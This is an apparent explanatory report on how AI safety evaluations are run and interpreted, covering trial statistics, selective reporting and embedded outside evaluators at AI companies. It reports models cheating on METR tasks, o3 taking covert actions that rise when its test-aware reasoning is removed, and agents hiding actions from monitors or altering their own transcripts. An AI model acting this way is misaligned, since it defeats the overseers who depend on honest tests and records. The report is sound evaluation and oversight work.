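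Evaluators can also estimate the rate of a rare failure by breaking it into stages, an old idea in statistics that *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) adapts for AI agents. Suppose an agent might find a password, log in with it and then delete files, and each step happens one time in 20 once the previous one has. The full sequence happens only once in 8,000 runs, but an evaluator can start a few hundred trials at each stage and multiply the rates. The result doesn't cover ways of deleting the files that don't involve a password.

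### Related trials and changed conditions

The 3/n bound assumes that the trials are independent. Test writers often reword each of a few hundred scenarios many times, and a model that handles one wording will usually handle the others. If the 30,000 trials were 300 scenarios in 100 wordings each, and the wording made no difference, the evaluator would effectively have 300 trials and a bound of 1 in 100.

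In most tests, the trials are partly correlated. The standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of related trials in a group and ρ is the correlation between them. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 30,000 trials count as about 8,800 and the upper bound on the failure rate rises to roughly 1 in 2,900. Kaur cautions that this correction is an approximation. By this reckoning, if an expert sends a hundred prompts and adjusts each one after reading the previous reply, the whole series counts as one trial.

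The bound also applies only to the kinds of task the evaluator tested. Suppose 1% of real tasks are of a kind she left out, perhaps because they involve half-broken software, and the agent misbehaves in one in 20 of them. Its overall failure rate is then at least 1 in 2,000, but 30,000 trials without misbehavior on the kinds of task she tested would not reveal it.

Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The test prompts clearly don't represent ordinary use. They might be closer to what real attackers type, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* that small changes in a prompt's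 wording can change scores a lot, and recommends testing several versions of each prompt.

### How much a pass should change someone's mind

After a clean test result, the chance that a safety condition holds still depends on how likely it was to be false beforehand and how often the test fails to detect a false condition.

If 100 of 1,000 safety conditions are false, a test that clears 95% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones will clear 855 true conditions and 30 false ones. The chance that a cleared condition is false is therefore 30 in 885, or 3.4%, down from 10% before the test. The table compares this test with a weaker one that clears 80% of false conditions.

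| | Clears 30% of false conditions | Clears 80% of false conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True conditions that pass | 855 | 855 |
| False conditions that pass | 30 | 80 |
| Chance that a condition is false after a pass | 3.4% | 8.6% |
| Chance that a condition is false after a fail | 61% | 31% |

A pass on the weaker test lowers the estimated probability that the condition is false only from 10% to 8.6%. A company whose models are safe can't tell the two tests apart, because both pass true conditions at the same rate. The difference shows only when someone runs them on a model known to be unsafe.

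Kaur recommends measuring how often a test misses a dangerous capability by running it on a positive control, a reference model known to have that capability. If the test misses the capability in three attempts out of ten, its false-clearance rate is about 30%. Kaur says AI companies routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their tests detect the capability in them.

The 10% starting figure is harder to estimate. A confident developer might start at 1% and, after a pass on the better test, put the chance that the condition was false at about 0.3%. A sceptical regulator who started at 30% would still put it at 12%. They could therefore disagree about the release even if they agreed on every detail of the test.

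### Selective reporting

Suppose a company runs five independent tests of a safety condition, each with a 30% chance of clearing the condition if it is false, and shows its board only one that passed. If the condition is false, all five tests will detect this only 17% of the time (0.7⁵), so the false-clearance rate is 83%, not the 30% the board assumes. After seeing the pass, the board should put the chance that the condition is false at about 8.5%, rather than the 3.4% that would be right if the company had run only one test.

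The results left out of the report could greatly change the estimated chance that the safety condition is false. Given all five results, that chance would be 41% if three tests passed and two failed, and well under 0.1% if all five passed.

A team can explain away failed tests and accept passing ones without anyone lying. It can sincerely believe that Tuesday's test failed because the sandbox crashed and Wednesday's because somebody wrote bad prompts, and never check the test that passed on Thursday for similar faults.

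The remedy is to register tests in advance. Before any test begins, the company gives an outsider a dated plan that names the model version, the number of trials, the scoring rule and the result that counts as a pass. Afterwards it reports every test on the list, including any it abandoned and why. The false-clearance rate is then that of the whole plan, and anyone can work it out beforehand. For example, a rule that at least four of the five tests must pass would clear 98% of true conditions and only 3% of false ones, which is better on both counts than any one of the tests alone. (The five tests have to be truly independent, and tests written by one team often aren't.)

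Kaur proposes that companies register the harms they will test for, the failure rates they hope to detect, how they will choose prompts, and how the result will affect the decision. Current reporting falls far short of this. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both failures and trials. A company can also get around registration by running tests privately and then registering only those it knows its model will pass. Preventing this requires someone who can see what has been running on the company's computers.

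### A registered trial that models outpaced

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work that someone could misuse. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. The participants spent eight weeks on tasks that stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

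Registration made this result harder to misrepresent. Among participants who attended regularly, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of those without it, a significant difference. Someone who wanted an alarming headline could have emphasized this difference. The researchers changed one pass mark after the sessions ended, but they did so before learning who had used AI, and they disclosed the change.

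Still, the trial is weak evidence that the models were safe. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group to succeed, but far fewer did. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled a beginner's odds. If a safety condition prohibited doubling those odds, a model that did so would still have passed about 64% of the time. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

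The results were also soon out of date. Participants began in June 2025 with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and two newer models came out before they finished in August. The paper appeared in February 2026, and Astra came out just over a year after the last session. The trial is good evidence that high scores on written biology questions can overstate how much a model helps in the lab. A decision-maker can't use it to determine whether Astra would help a beginner, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case.

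### One model with three scores

The choice of scoring rule can matter as much as the number of trials. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids.

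| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | outside the range METR considers reliable |

If a safety condition had set a limit of 50 hours, the model would have met it under the first rule and broken it under the others. Counting a cheat as a failure makes sense for measuring whether the model does the work as asked. But a model that cheats might also have been able to do the task honestly, so this rule can make it look less capable than it is.

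METR published all three figures but didn't consider any of them robust. If it had registered its standard scoring rule and reported only 11.3 hours, it would have followed the procedure while hiding that the figure wasn't robust. A registered plan should therefore also list the other scorings the evaluator will report.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond existing models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That seems reasonable, though the outside evaluation then depended partly on the company's own numbers.

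### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It makes a test result less reliable only if the model then behaves differently, so *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, examines recognition and changes in behaviour separately. Some tests are also easier to recognise than others. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) built a tool that measures how reliably models recognise tests and how recognisable each test is.

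The clearest evidence that a model's awareness of being tested can change its behaviour comes from an experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI, summarised in Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). OpenAI's o3 took covert actions (secretly doing something it shouldn't) in 13.2% of cases. When the researchers removed its written reasoning about being in a test, the rate rose to 24.2%. In the reverse experiment, inserting such reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. If o3 behaves in real use as it did with that reasoning removed, an ordinary test would have understated its rate of covert actions by almost half.

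Reading a model's reasoning doesn't always reveal this awareness. Apollo Research notes that Anthropic looked for signs of it in the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found them in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned it in writing in only 0.8%. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need access to this internal activity. (As an evaluator itself, it has an interest in the answer.)

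More trials don't fix the problem, because a model that behaves well whenever it recognises the test will keep doing so however many trials are run. Suppose the better test from the earlier example catches 70% of false conditions, but an unsafe model recognises it 70% of the time and then behaves perfectly. The test now catches only 21% of false conditions and clears the other 79%, so it performs almost the same as the weaker test.

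Evaluation awareness also makes it harder to interpret an apparent improvement in a model's behaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour was so easy to see, since OpenAI would probably also have noticed something worse. If a later model shows much less bad behaviour, METR might become more worried, because the model could have become either better behaved or better at avoiding detection. METR doesn't think a traditional evaluation before deployment can show which of these happened.

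### Tests before and after safeguards

A dangerous-capability test can measure the model alone or the product that customers use, which may have safeguards such as filters, monitoring and training to refuse harmful requests. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that companies should run both tests and report both results. Testing without safeguards shows what somebody could do after stealing the model or bypassing the safeguards, and testing with them shows how hard they are to bypass.

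Their case study used models that are now old. GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70–75% on questions about potentially dangerous chemistry. When the researchers reworded the questions as requests an attacker might make, GPT-4o complied with half and o1 with fewer than 15%. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it scored only 45% on the chemistry. A capability test alone would have rated GPT-4o and o1 equally dangerous, while a refusal test alone would have grouped o1 with Gemini, even though o1 would be more dangerous if the safeguards failed. The researchers couldn't get versions without safeguards, so they measured capability with questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. METR had better access with GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI supplied both the final version and one that it called "railfree".

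Even good safeguards can give much less protection against an attacker who can try repeatedly. If a model without safeguards can do a harmful task 40% of the time and the safeguards stop 95% of requests, each attempt has a 2% chance of success. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

The distinction also helps to work out which results a later change makes void:

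| Change after testing | Result without safeguards | Result with safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Further training | Void | Void |
| New tools, or better instructions for using them | May now be too low | Void |
| A filter made more lenient | Still valid | Void |
| Access for many more customers | Still valid | Valid for each attempt, but there will be more attempts |

A company that loosens an overcautious filter the day before launch doesn't have to repeat weeks of capability tests, but it can no longer cite the refusal rate it measured before the change. This assumes the company deploys the version it says it tested, and an outsider would need separate proof of that.

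### Acting on imperfect tests

Test results are still useful despite these weaknesses. Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce told NPR that they are among the industry's best evidence on safety. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies the risk of losing control of AI, said it is very hard to know what results mean outside the test setting. But he thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks to pursue some long-term goal.

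Kaur sets out a standard rule for acting on such evidence. If releasing an unsafe model would be 20 times as bad as delaying a safe one, the company should release only if the condition is at least 20 times as likely to be true as false. In the earlier example, a condition that passes the better test is 28 times as likely to be true as false (855 to 30), so the company can release the model. A condition that passes the weaker test is only 11 times as likely to be true, so the company should wait even though its model passed.

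Failing the weaker test can be reason enough to delay a release, although a company could fairly object that more than two-thirds of these delays would be unnecessary. Of the 65 conditions that fail the test, 45 are actually true and 20 are false, so a failed condition has a 31% chance of being false. Delay is the better choice if an unsafe release is more than about two and a quarter times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and for the harms that safety frameworks cover, it is surely much worse than that.

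The company can also release the model to fewer people. Suppose an unsafe general release would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, so that even a pass on the better test isn't enough. Restricting the model to vetted customers might cut the potential harm to a twentieth and the benefit to a quarter. The ratio of potential harm to lost benefit then falls from 100 to 20, and the same pass justifies the smaller release. OpenAI did something similar with Astra when it initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

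Kaur's rule doesn't specify who should choose the number 20. A chief executive with a launch date will tend to think delay is expensive, while people outside the company, who would suffer some of the harm, might choose 1,000.

A delay is also more useful if evaluators can use the time. Sixteen more business days with Astra would have given SecureBio the minimum time that its standard says is often necessary.

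## Giving outside evaluators access inside the company

An outside evaluator needs access to the company as well as the model to check conditions about how the model was trained or what the company's own staff allow it to do. SecureBio could not have learned these things about OpenAI's model by spending more time with the finished version.

### From queries to live systems

Evaluators with the least access can only send the model questions and read its answers, much as a customer does. They can check whether the model can write a working exploit, or how often it refuses harmful requests. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argued that, for an evaluation to be rigorous, evaluators should also look inside the model to find out why it behaves as it does.

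Evaluators with inside access can record the model's internal activity or test checkpoints, the versions that a company saves during training. Testing checkpoints is useful because training can hide a problem without fixing it. Halfway through training, a model may write openly about deceiving its users, then learn to phrase such thoughts innocently, so that the released version shows no sign of the problem. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that checkpoints are fairly easy to share. A company can share them the same way it shares a finished model, and evaluators can test them while training continues.

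Some safety conditions concern how a model is trained. Anthropic has reported that, because of a technical error, a model was rewarded partly for what it wrote in its scratchpad, where it reasons before answering, in 8% of the episodes in a training process. Such rewards can teach a model to hide its reasoning. An evaluator checking for this error needs the training records, because questioning the finished model could not have established that it occurred.

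Access to a model's internals is also riskier to give. Someone who stole a remote evaluator's login might be able to take the model or remove its safeguards. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that evaluators need more than query access, and a section of their paper covers the security that remote access would require.

Documents let an evaluator check procedures and reasoning. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places. A reader can catch a conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence, but will find it much harder to catch a false statement or an experiment that nobody wrote up.

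Employees know things that the documents leave out. For example, a procedure may require someone to review every alarm, while the night-shift engineer knows that she clears forty at once before going home. Interviews are probably the best way to find out whether people follow a procedure, but evaluators can seldom prove what they hear without a supporting record.

The deepest access is to live systems, where an evaluator can send test activity through the company's monitor, try to break out of its sandbox, and see whether anyone responds to any alarm this sets off. If the company built a copy for her to test from outside, she would struggle to confirm that it matched the live systems, which keep changing.

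An embedded assessment combines all of these. Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, define it as one in which the evaluator has roughly the same access as employees who carry out similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. The evaluator typically works in the company's offices. Food inspectors also work on site, because a diner can't tell from the meal whether the kitchen's fridge is cold.

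### What an auditor can conclude

Even an evaluator working inside the company depends on it to some extent. In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should state how much they take on trust, using a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly draws conclusions about one system. For example, she might conclude that a model's filters stopped 97% of the attacks she tried, assuming the company gave her the version it will release. Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level reached in practice at the time and recommended it as a starting point for frontier AI in general.

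At AAL-2, an outside evaluator sees more non-public information, relies less on what the company tells her, and examines the company as a whole. She can then judge how the company manages its risks, including risks from models it never releases. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

At AAL-3 and AAL-4 the auditor takes still less for granted, and at AAL-4 she can rule out that the company deceived her about anything significant. Neither level is feasible yet, according to the paper. AAL-4 is difficult because a company could show an auditor complete and accurate logs from nine computing clusters and never mention a tenth. If she worked in the building for four months, she would have a fair chance of hearing about the tenth cluster, but if she heard nothing, she still couldn't rule it out.

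A higher level means the conclusion is more reliable, even if the conclusion is that the company is badly run. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to expire automatically if any of those assumptions stops being true. Some of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out such assessments and benefit from demand for them.

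### Three engagements in 2026

Evaluators carried out three assessments inside AI companies between March and August 2026. Two of them took place at OpenAI that summer and both involved METR and Redwood Research, so they are easy to confuse.

| | Anthropic's monitoring | The Hugging Face incident | OpenAI's monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When | March | July and August | 21 July to 11 August |
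| Evaluators | One person from METR | Two people from METR and one from Redwood | One person from each |
| Length | Three weeks | Six days on site | About three weeks |
| Access | Some of the systems that monitor and restrict internal agents | Agents' transcripts and messages | Internal code, documents and some technical staff |
| Main limit | Covered only part of the monitoring | No use of the model involved and no direct access to infrastructure data | OpenAI staff accompanied the evaluators, who didn't verify the fixes |

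At Anthropic, an evaluator from METR attacked the company's monitoring to find what it would miss. METR (2026) gave Anthropic a 26-page report, showed a redacted version to some of its own staff, and published more detailed findings in May. Some agent activity never reached the monitors, and simple tricks could deceive them about activity that did. METR described one of the flaws as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which supports giving evaluators inside access. But Charnock and colleagues point out that METR's account doesn't mention testing what happens after an alarm. The exercise therefore covered two parts of a typical monitoring condition, whether the monitor receives all activity and whether it detects violations, but not whether anyone responds in time.

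The Hugging Face investigation began after the harm had happened, to find out what the agents had done and why. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave the investigators two days on site and later invited them back twice. They had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine. To read all the entries in six days, three people would each have had to read more than 66,000 a day.

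They gave much of the work to AI agents instead, at a cost of about $400,000. They acknowledged in their report that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". The records were also unreliable, so an evaluator with every log the company has might still not know what happened. The investigators estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used techniques that made the record differ from what they did.

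The third engagement examined how OpenAI monitors its agents, and was much more like the one at Anthropic. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, seven weeks after the release of GPT-6 Astra.

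The review covered OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on 21 July. OpenAI was already expanding the system during the review, so by the time of the Astra decision the findings partly described an older version. Still, at each company, one or two people found new flaws within about three weeks, which suggests there were many.

### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every frontier AI company to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so. Under his pledge, quoted in full in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), the evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would also bring in evaluators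 with employee-like access.

Neither pledge specified which employee's level of access it meant. A receptionist has different access from a chief scientist, and even senior engineers usually can't read everything. Six days later, Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should be able to see.

#### Anthropic and METR

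Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's team had started work. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

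The evaluators still can't see customer data, legally privileged material, or the model's architecture (its design). Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak because the evaluators may also work with other companies, but it says it will generally try to share them, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason. The evaluators' METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

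CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with METR alone in the highest. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, which is for narrow investigations. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it may widen SecureBio's access afterwards.

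#### OpenAI and its four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro reported that OpenAI presented the assessments as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September. thezvi finds that plausible but notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Published terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
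| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with staff contacts that OpenAI approves |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, in two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | "Agreed access", narrower than METR had proposed in October |
| Transluce | What is missing from OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
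| Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models | Training runs, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | "Deep access", with OpenAI's own researchers as the main audience |

The assessors can use some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. This is more access than evaluators normally get, and it may be enough for the training-related work. But OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

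Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI's staff can give an internal model access to Slack, so the model may be able to read messages that its assessors cannot.

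### Talking to employees

Apollo can talk freely only to OpenAI employees on an approved list. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve the company before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and can request official statements about things they learn informally.

Employees on a list like this know they are allowed to talk, and the company can choose people who understand the work. But the person with the most worrying information may not be an obvious choice. One of the warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face was a crashed server, and whoever repaired it would probably not have been on a list of alignment researchers. That employee could still have gone to the assessors, but not without OpenAI knowing.

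She might mind a lot, because OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over contact with outsiders. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang lost their jobs around the start of October 2026. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI alleged they had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

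The researchers say the stated reason was a pretext. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job." He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denies ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

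OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that all three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company refers to a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had described, but doesn't specify the breach. The company also said it has never fired anyone for raising concerns. It said it would go ahead with outside assessments, and it did.

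Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. The researchers may have shared something they shouldn't have, and companies ordinarily keep the details of a dismissal private. But employees don't know the details either, and if they know only that a colleague whose job was to talk to METR was dismissed over how he did it, cautious people will tell evaluators less. The three researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid. OpenAI could reduce this fear, without discussing the case, by publishing clear rules on what employees may tell an assessor.

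The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff (NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*). Such interviews would help most with employees who are afraid to speak.

### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's assessment at OpenAI is a useful example because it starts from definite claims that could turn out to be false. They concern subversion, which means a model covertly working against its developers' intentions:

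- Training did not give models an incentive to engage in subversion.
- Strong evaluations and attacks by testers do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model reasoned about subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

Apollo could begin to check the second claim with queries alone. To check the first, it needs training data, checkpoints and records of how OpenAI intervened in training, because a reward for bad behaviour may leave no visible sign in the finished model. The first stage of the assessment includes access to all of these, but only for selected models and relevant data.

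The third claim covers everything that OpenAI's models have done inside the company, which is more than anyone can read. Suppose Apollo picks 3,000 work sessions at random and finds no subversion. It can then be 95% confident that fewer than about one session in 1,000 involves an attempt. If OpenAI ran a million sessions, almost 1,000 of them could still involve an attempt. If OpenAI had chosen the 3,000 sessions, Apollo couldn't calculate any limit. The right to choose the sample may therefore be more useful to an evaluator than a much larger sample that the company selects.

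The other claims also depend partly on the fourth. Finding no suspicious reasoning in the logs is reassuring only if such reasoning would appear there. This may be becoming less likely, since Astra's written reasoning was less useful to monitors than its predecessor's. Apollo could investigate by instructing a model to attempt subversion and counting how often the monitors notice, but a model following instructions may not hide its reasoning as well as one that is trying to subvert oversight on its own.

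OpenAI describes the assessments as complementing its safety cases, and the claims would fit well into one. If Apollo finds that a claim fails, OpenAI will know which part of the argument to repair.

### Trade secrets and employee-like access

AI companies have real reasons to limit access. Evaluators who work in the building may overhear conversations about unrelated projects or learn how the engineers solve a problem, and a company cannot redact what evaluators remember. Companies worry that evaluators will take this knowledge to competitors.

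Other fields let outsiders see valuable secrets under tight controls. In patent cases, the other side's experts read source code on secured computers and can't take copies away. The European Central Bank's inspectors work in a lockable room in the bank they are inspecting and can read its systems but not change them. Senior bank examiners in the United States must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar waiting periods before evaluators can join a competitor. They note that evaluators might then be less of a risk than the company's own employees, who may be able to move directly. They also argue that on-site work can be safer than remote access, because the company doesn't have to send sensitive material or passwords over the internet.

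An evaluator can also examine sensitive material and publish only her conclusion, as Apollo Research proposes for training records. This lets the company support a claim in public without revealing how it trains its models.

Anthropic's exclusion of model architecture seems reasonable for tests of what a model does, but it would limit METR's study of the model's written reasoning. A change in architecture could give future models more control over that reasoning, or let them do more of it in a form that people can't read. METR could measure how readable the current model's reasoning is, but without the architecture it would find it harder to explain a decline or predict the next one. METR's ability to explain and predict such declines therefore depends heavily on how often Anthropic decides there is a strong enough reason to share withheld information.

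Evaluators may also find something embarrassing or illegal, which gives companies a less sympathetic reason for caution. A federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Inviting evaluators into an AI company creates similar documents, which a competitor that refuses evaluators would not have. California is suing OpenAI, so this is a practical concern. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will mostly have to live with this risk, because an assessment that could never find wrongdoing wouldn't reassure anyone. Requiring every company to have evaluators would at least remove the advantage of refusing.

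Critics say OpenAI's terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Von Arx asked people to imagine being an "employee" who may discuss company information only with approved coworkers and has no access to Slack. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. thezvi was pleased that the assessments were happening at all, and with credible partners, but also thought they did not meet the pledge.

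OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That may well be true, and some of the access goes further than anything outsiders had before, but it is still hard to call it employee-like. A company can protect its trade secrets by excluding specific projects, as Anthropic does with architecture, without deciding which employees an assessor may meet. On the published terms, Anthropic has come much closer to its pledge than OpenAI has.

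Gyges doubts that even full access would make METR a meaningful check on Anthropic. He argued in September, before Anthropic announced its terms, that METR has too few staff, too little independence, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. Six people can't inspect everything at a company of Anthropic's size, and the access remains voluntary. But a company that ended its evaluators' access would have to explain why, which is some deterrent.

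### Duration, timing and escalation

Evaluators working inside a company can be there at the wrong time, or can find a problem and have nobody to report it to. Charnock and colleagues examine seven choices in designing an assessment, and three of them (duration, timing and escalation) largely determine whether a finding can affect a decision.

An assessment can last for a fixed period, for as long as the work requires, or continuously. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are a fixed period, which makes staffing and costs easier to plan. The Hugging Face investigation had to be extended from two days to six because the work required it. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment because monitoring and models change so quickly that findings soon go out of date, and because evaluators who stay can check whether the company's fixes work. Anthropic pledged ongoing access of this kind.

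One proposal is to hold periodic reviews until continuous assessment is feasible, with further reviews after serious incidents or major changes. The company could also call evaluators in whenever it likes, or evaluators could arrive unannounced.

The best timing for a visit depends on the condition being checked. If a model must pass a test before release, the evaluator needs to visit before then. If a monitor must cover every training run, a visit that the company has known about for a month is weak evidence that the monitor was running during the other eleven months of the year. An unannounced visit gives much stronger evidence. Evaluators with permanent access can make unannounced checks without arranging a visit.

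Escalation means taking a finding to someone with more power. Suppose an embedded evaluator discovers on Tuesday that nobody has been monitoring the test runs of a model due for release on Friday. Charnock and colleagues recommend public reports at least every three months, but the next report could come too late to affect this release. The evaluator needs to know whom to call, and that person must be able to delay the release.

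The paper sets out four options for handling evaluators' concerns: no formal procedure, a senior employee responsible for safety, an independent body such as the board, or a government agency. It recommends making a named senior employee formally accountable for the company's response, and sending serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body. As embedded assessments mature, evaluators should also be able to take particularly serious concerns to a government body if the company's procedures have failed to deal with them.

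Charnock and colleagues give OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as examples of oversight bodies. OpenAI's committee can halt a release, so it could act on the evaluator's call before Friday. Anthropic's trust did not have that power under the company's 2025 policy. Trustees who received the call on Tuesday could have asked questions, and perhaps chosen a different board the following year.

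## Who chooses, pays and edits the evaluator

An evaluator who uses sound methods and works in the company's offices can still produce a misleading report if the company chose her, pays her or edits what she writes.

Suppose five outside organisations could each estimate how often a model helps with cyberattacks. All five are honest and competent, but they disagree about what counts as help rather than harmless information, so their estimates would range from 2% to 6%, with an average of 4%. A company that knows how each one judges can hire the one likely to report 2%. The public would then see half the figure that a randomly chosen evaluator would give on average, without anyone having lied.

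Payment matters most in borderline cases. An evaluator who hopes for another contract has a reason to count doubtful answers as harmless, perhaps without noticing. If the company can edit her report, it can keep the 2% figure and cut the page explaining why it is uncertain.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to reduce these biases comes from factory audits. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the factories in the state with the greatest potential to pollute had needed a yearly emissions audit, which went to the state regulator. Auditors had to have technical qualifications, couldn't audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

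Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The average price was about $480, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly $800, so evidently many auditors were not taking all the measurements.

The researchers took all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and randomly put about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
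- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

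Checking even one reading in five can deter an auditor from repeatedly inventing them. If the checks are independent and an auditor invents the readings from ten visits, engineers have an 89% chance of repeating at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

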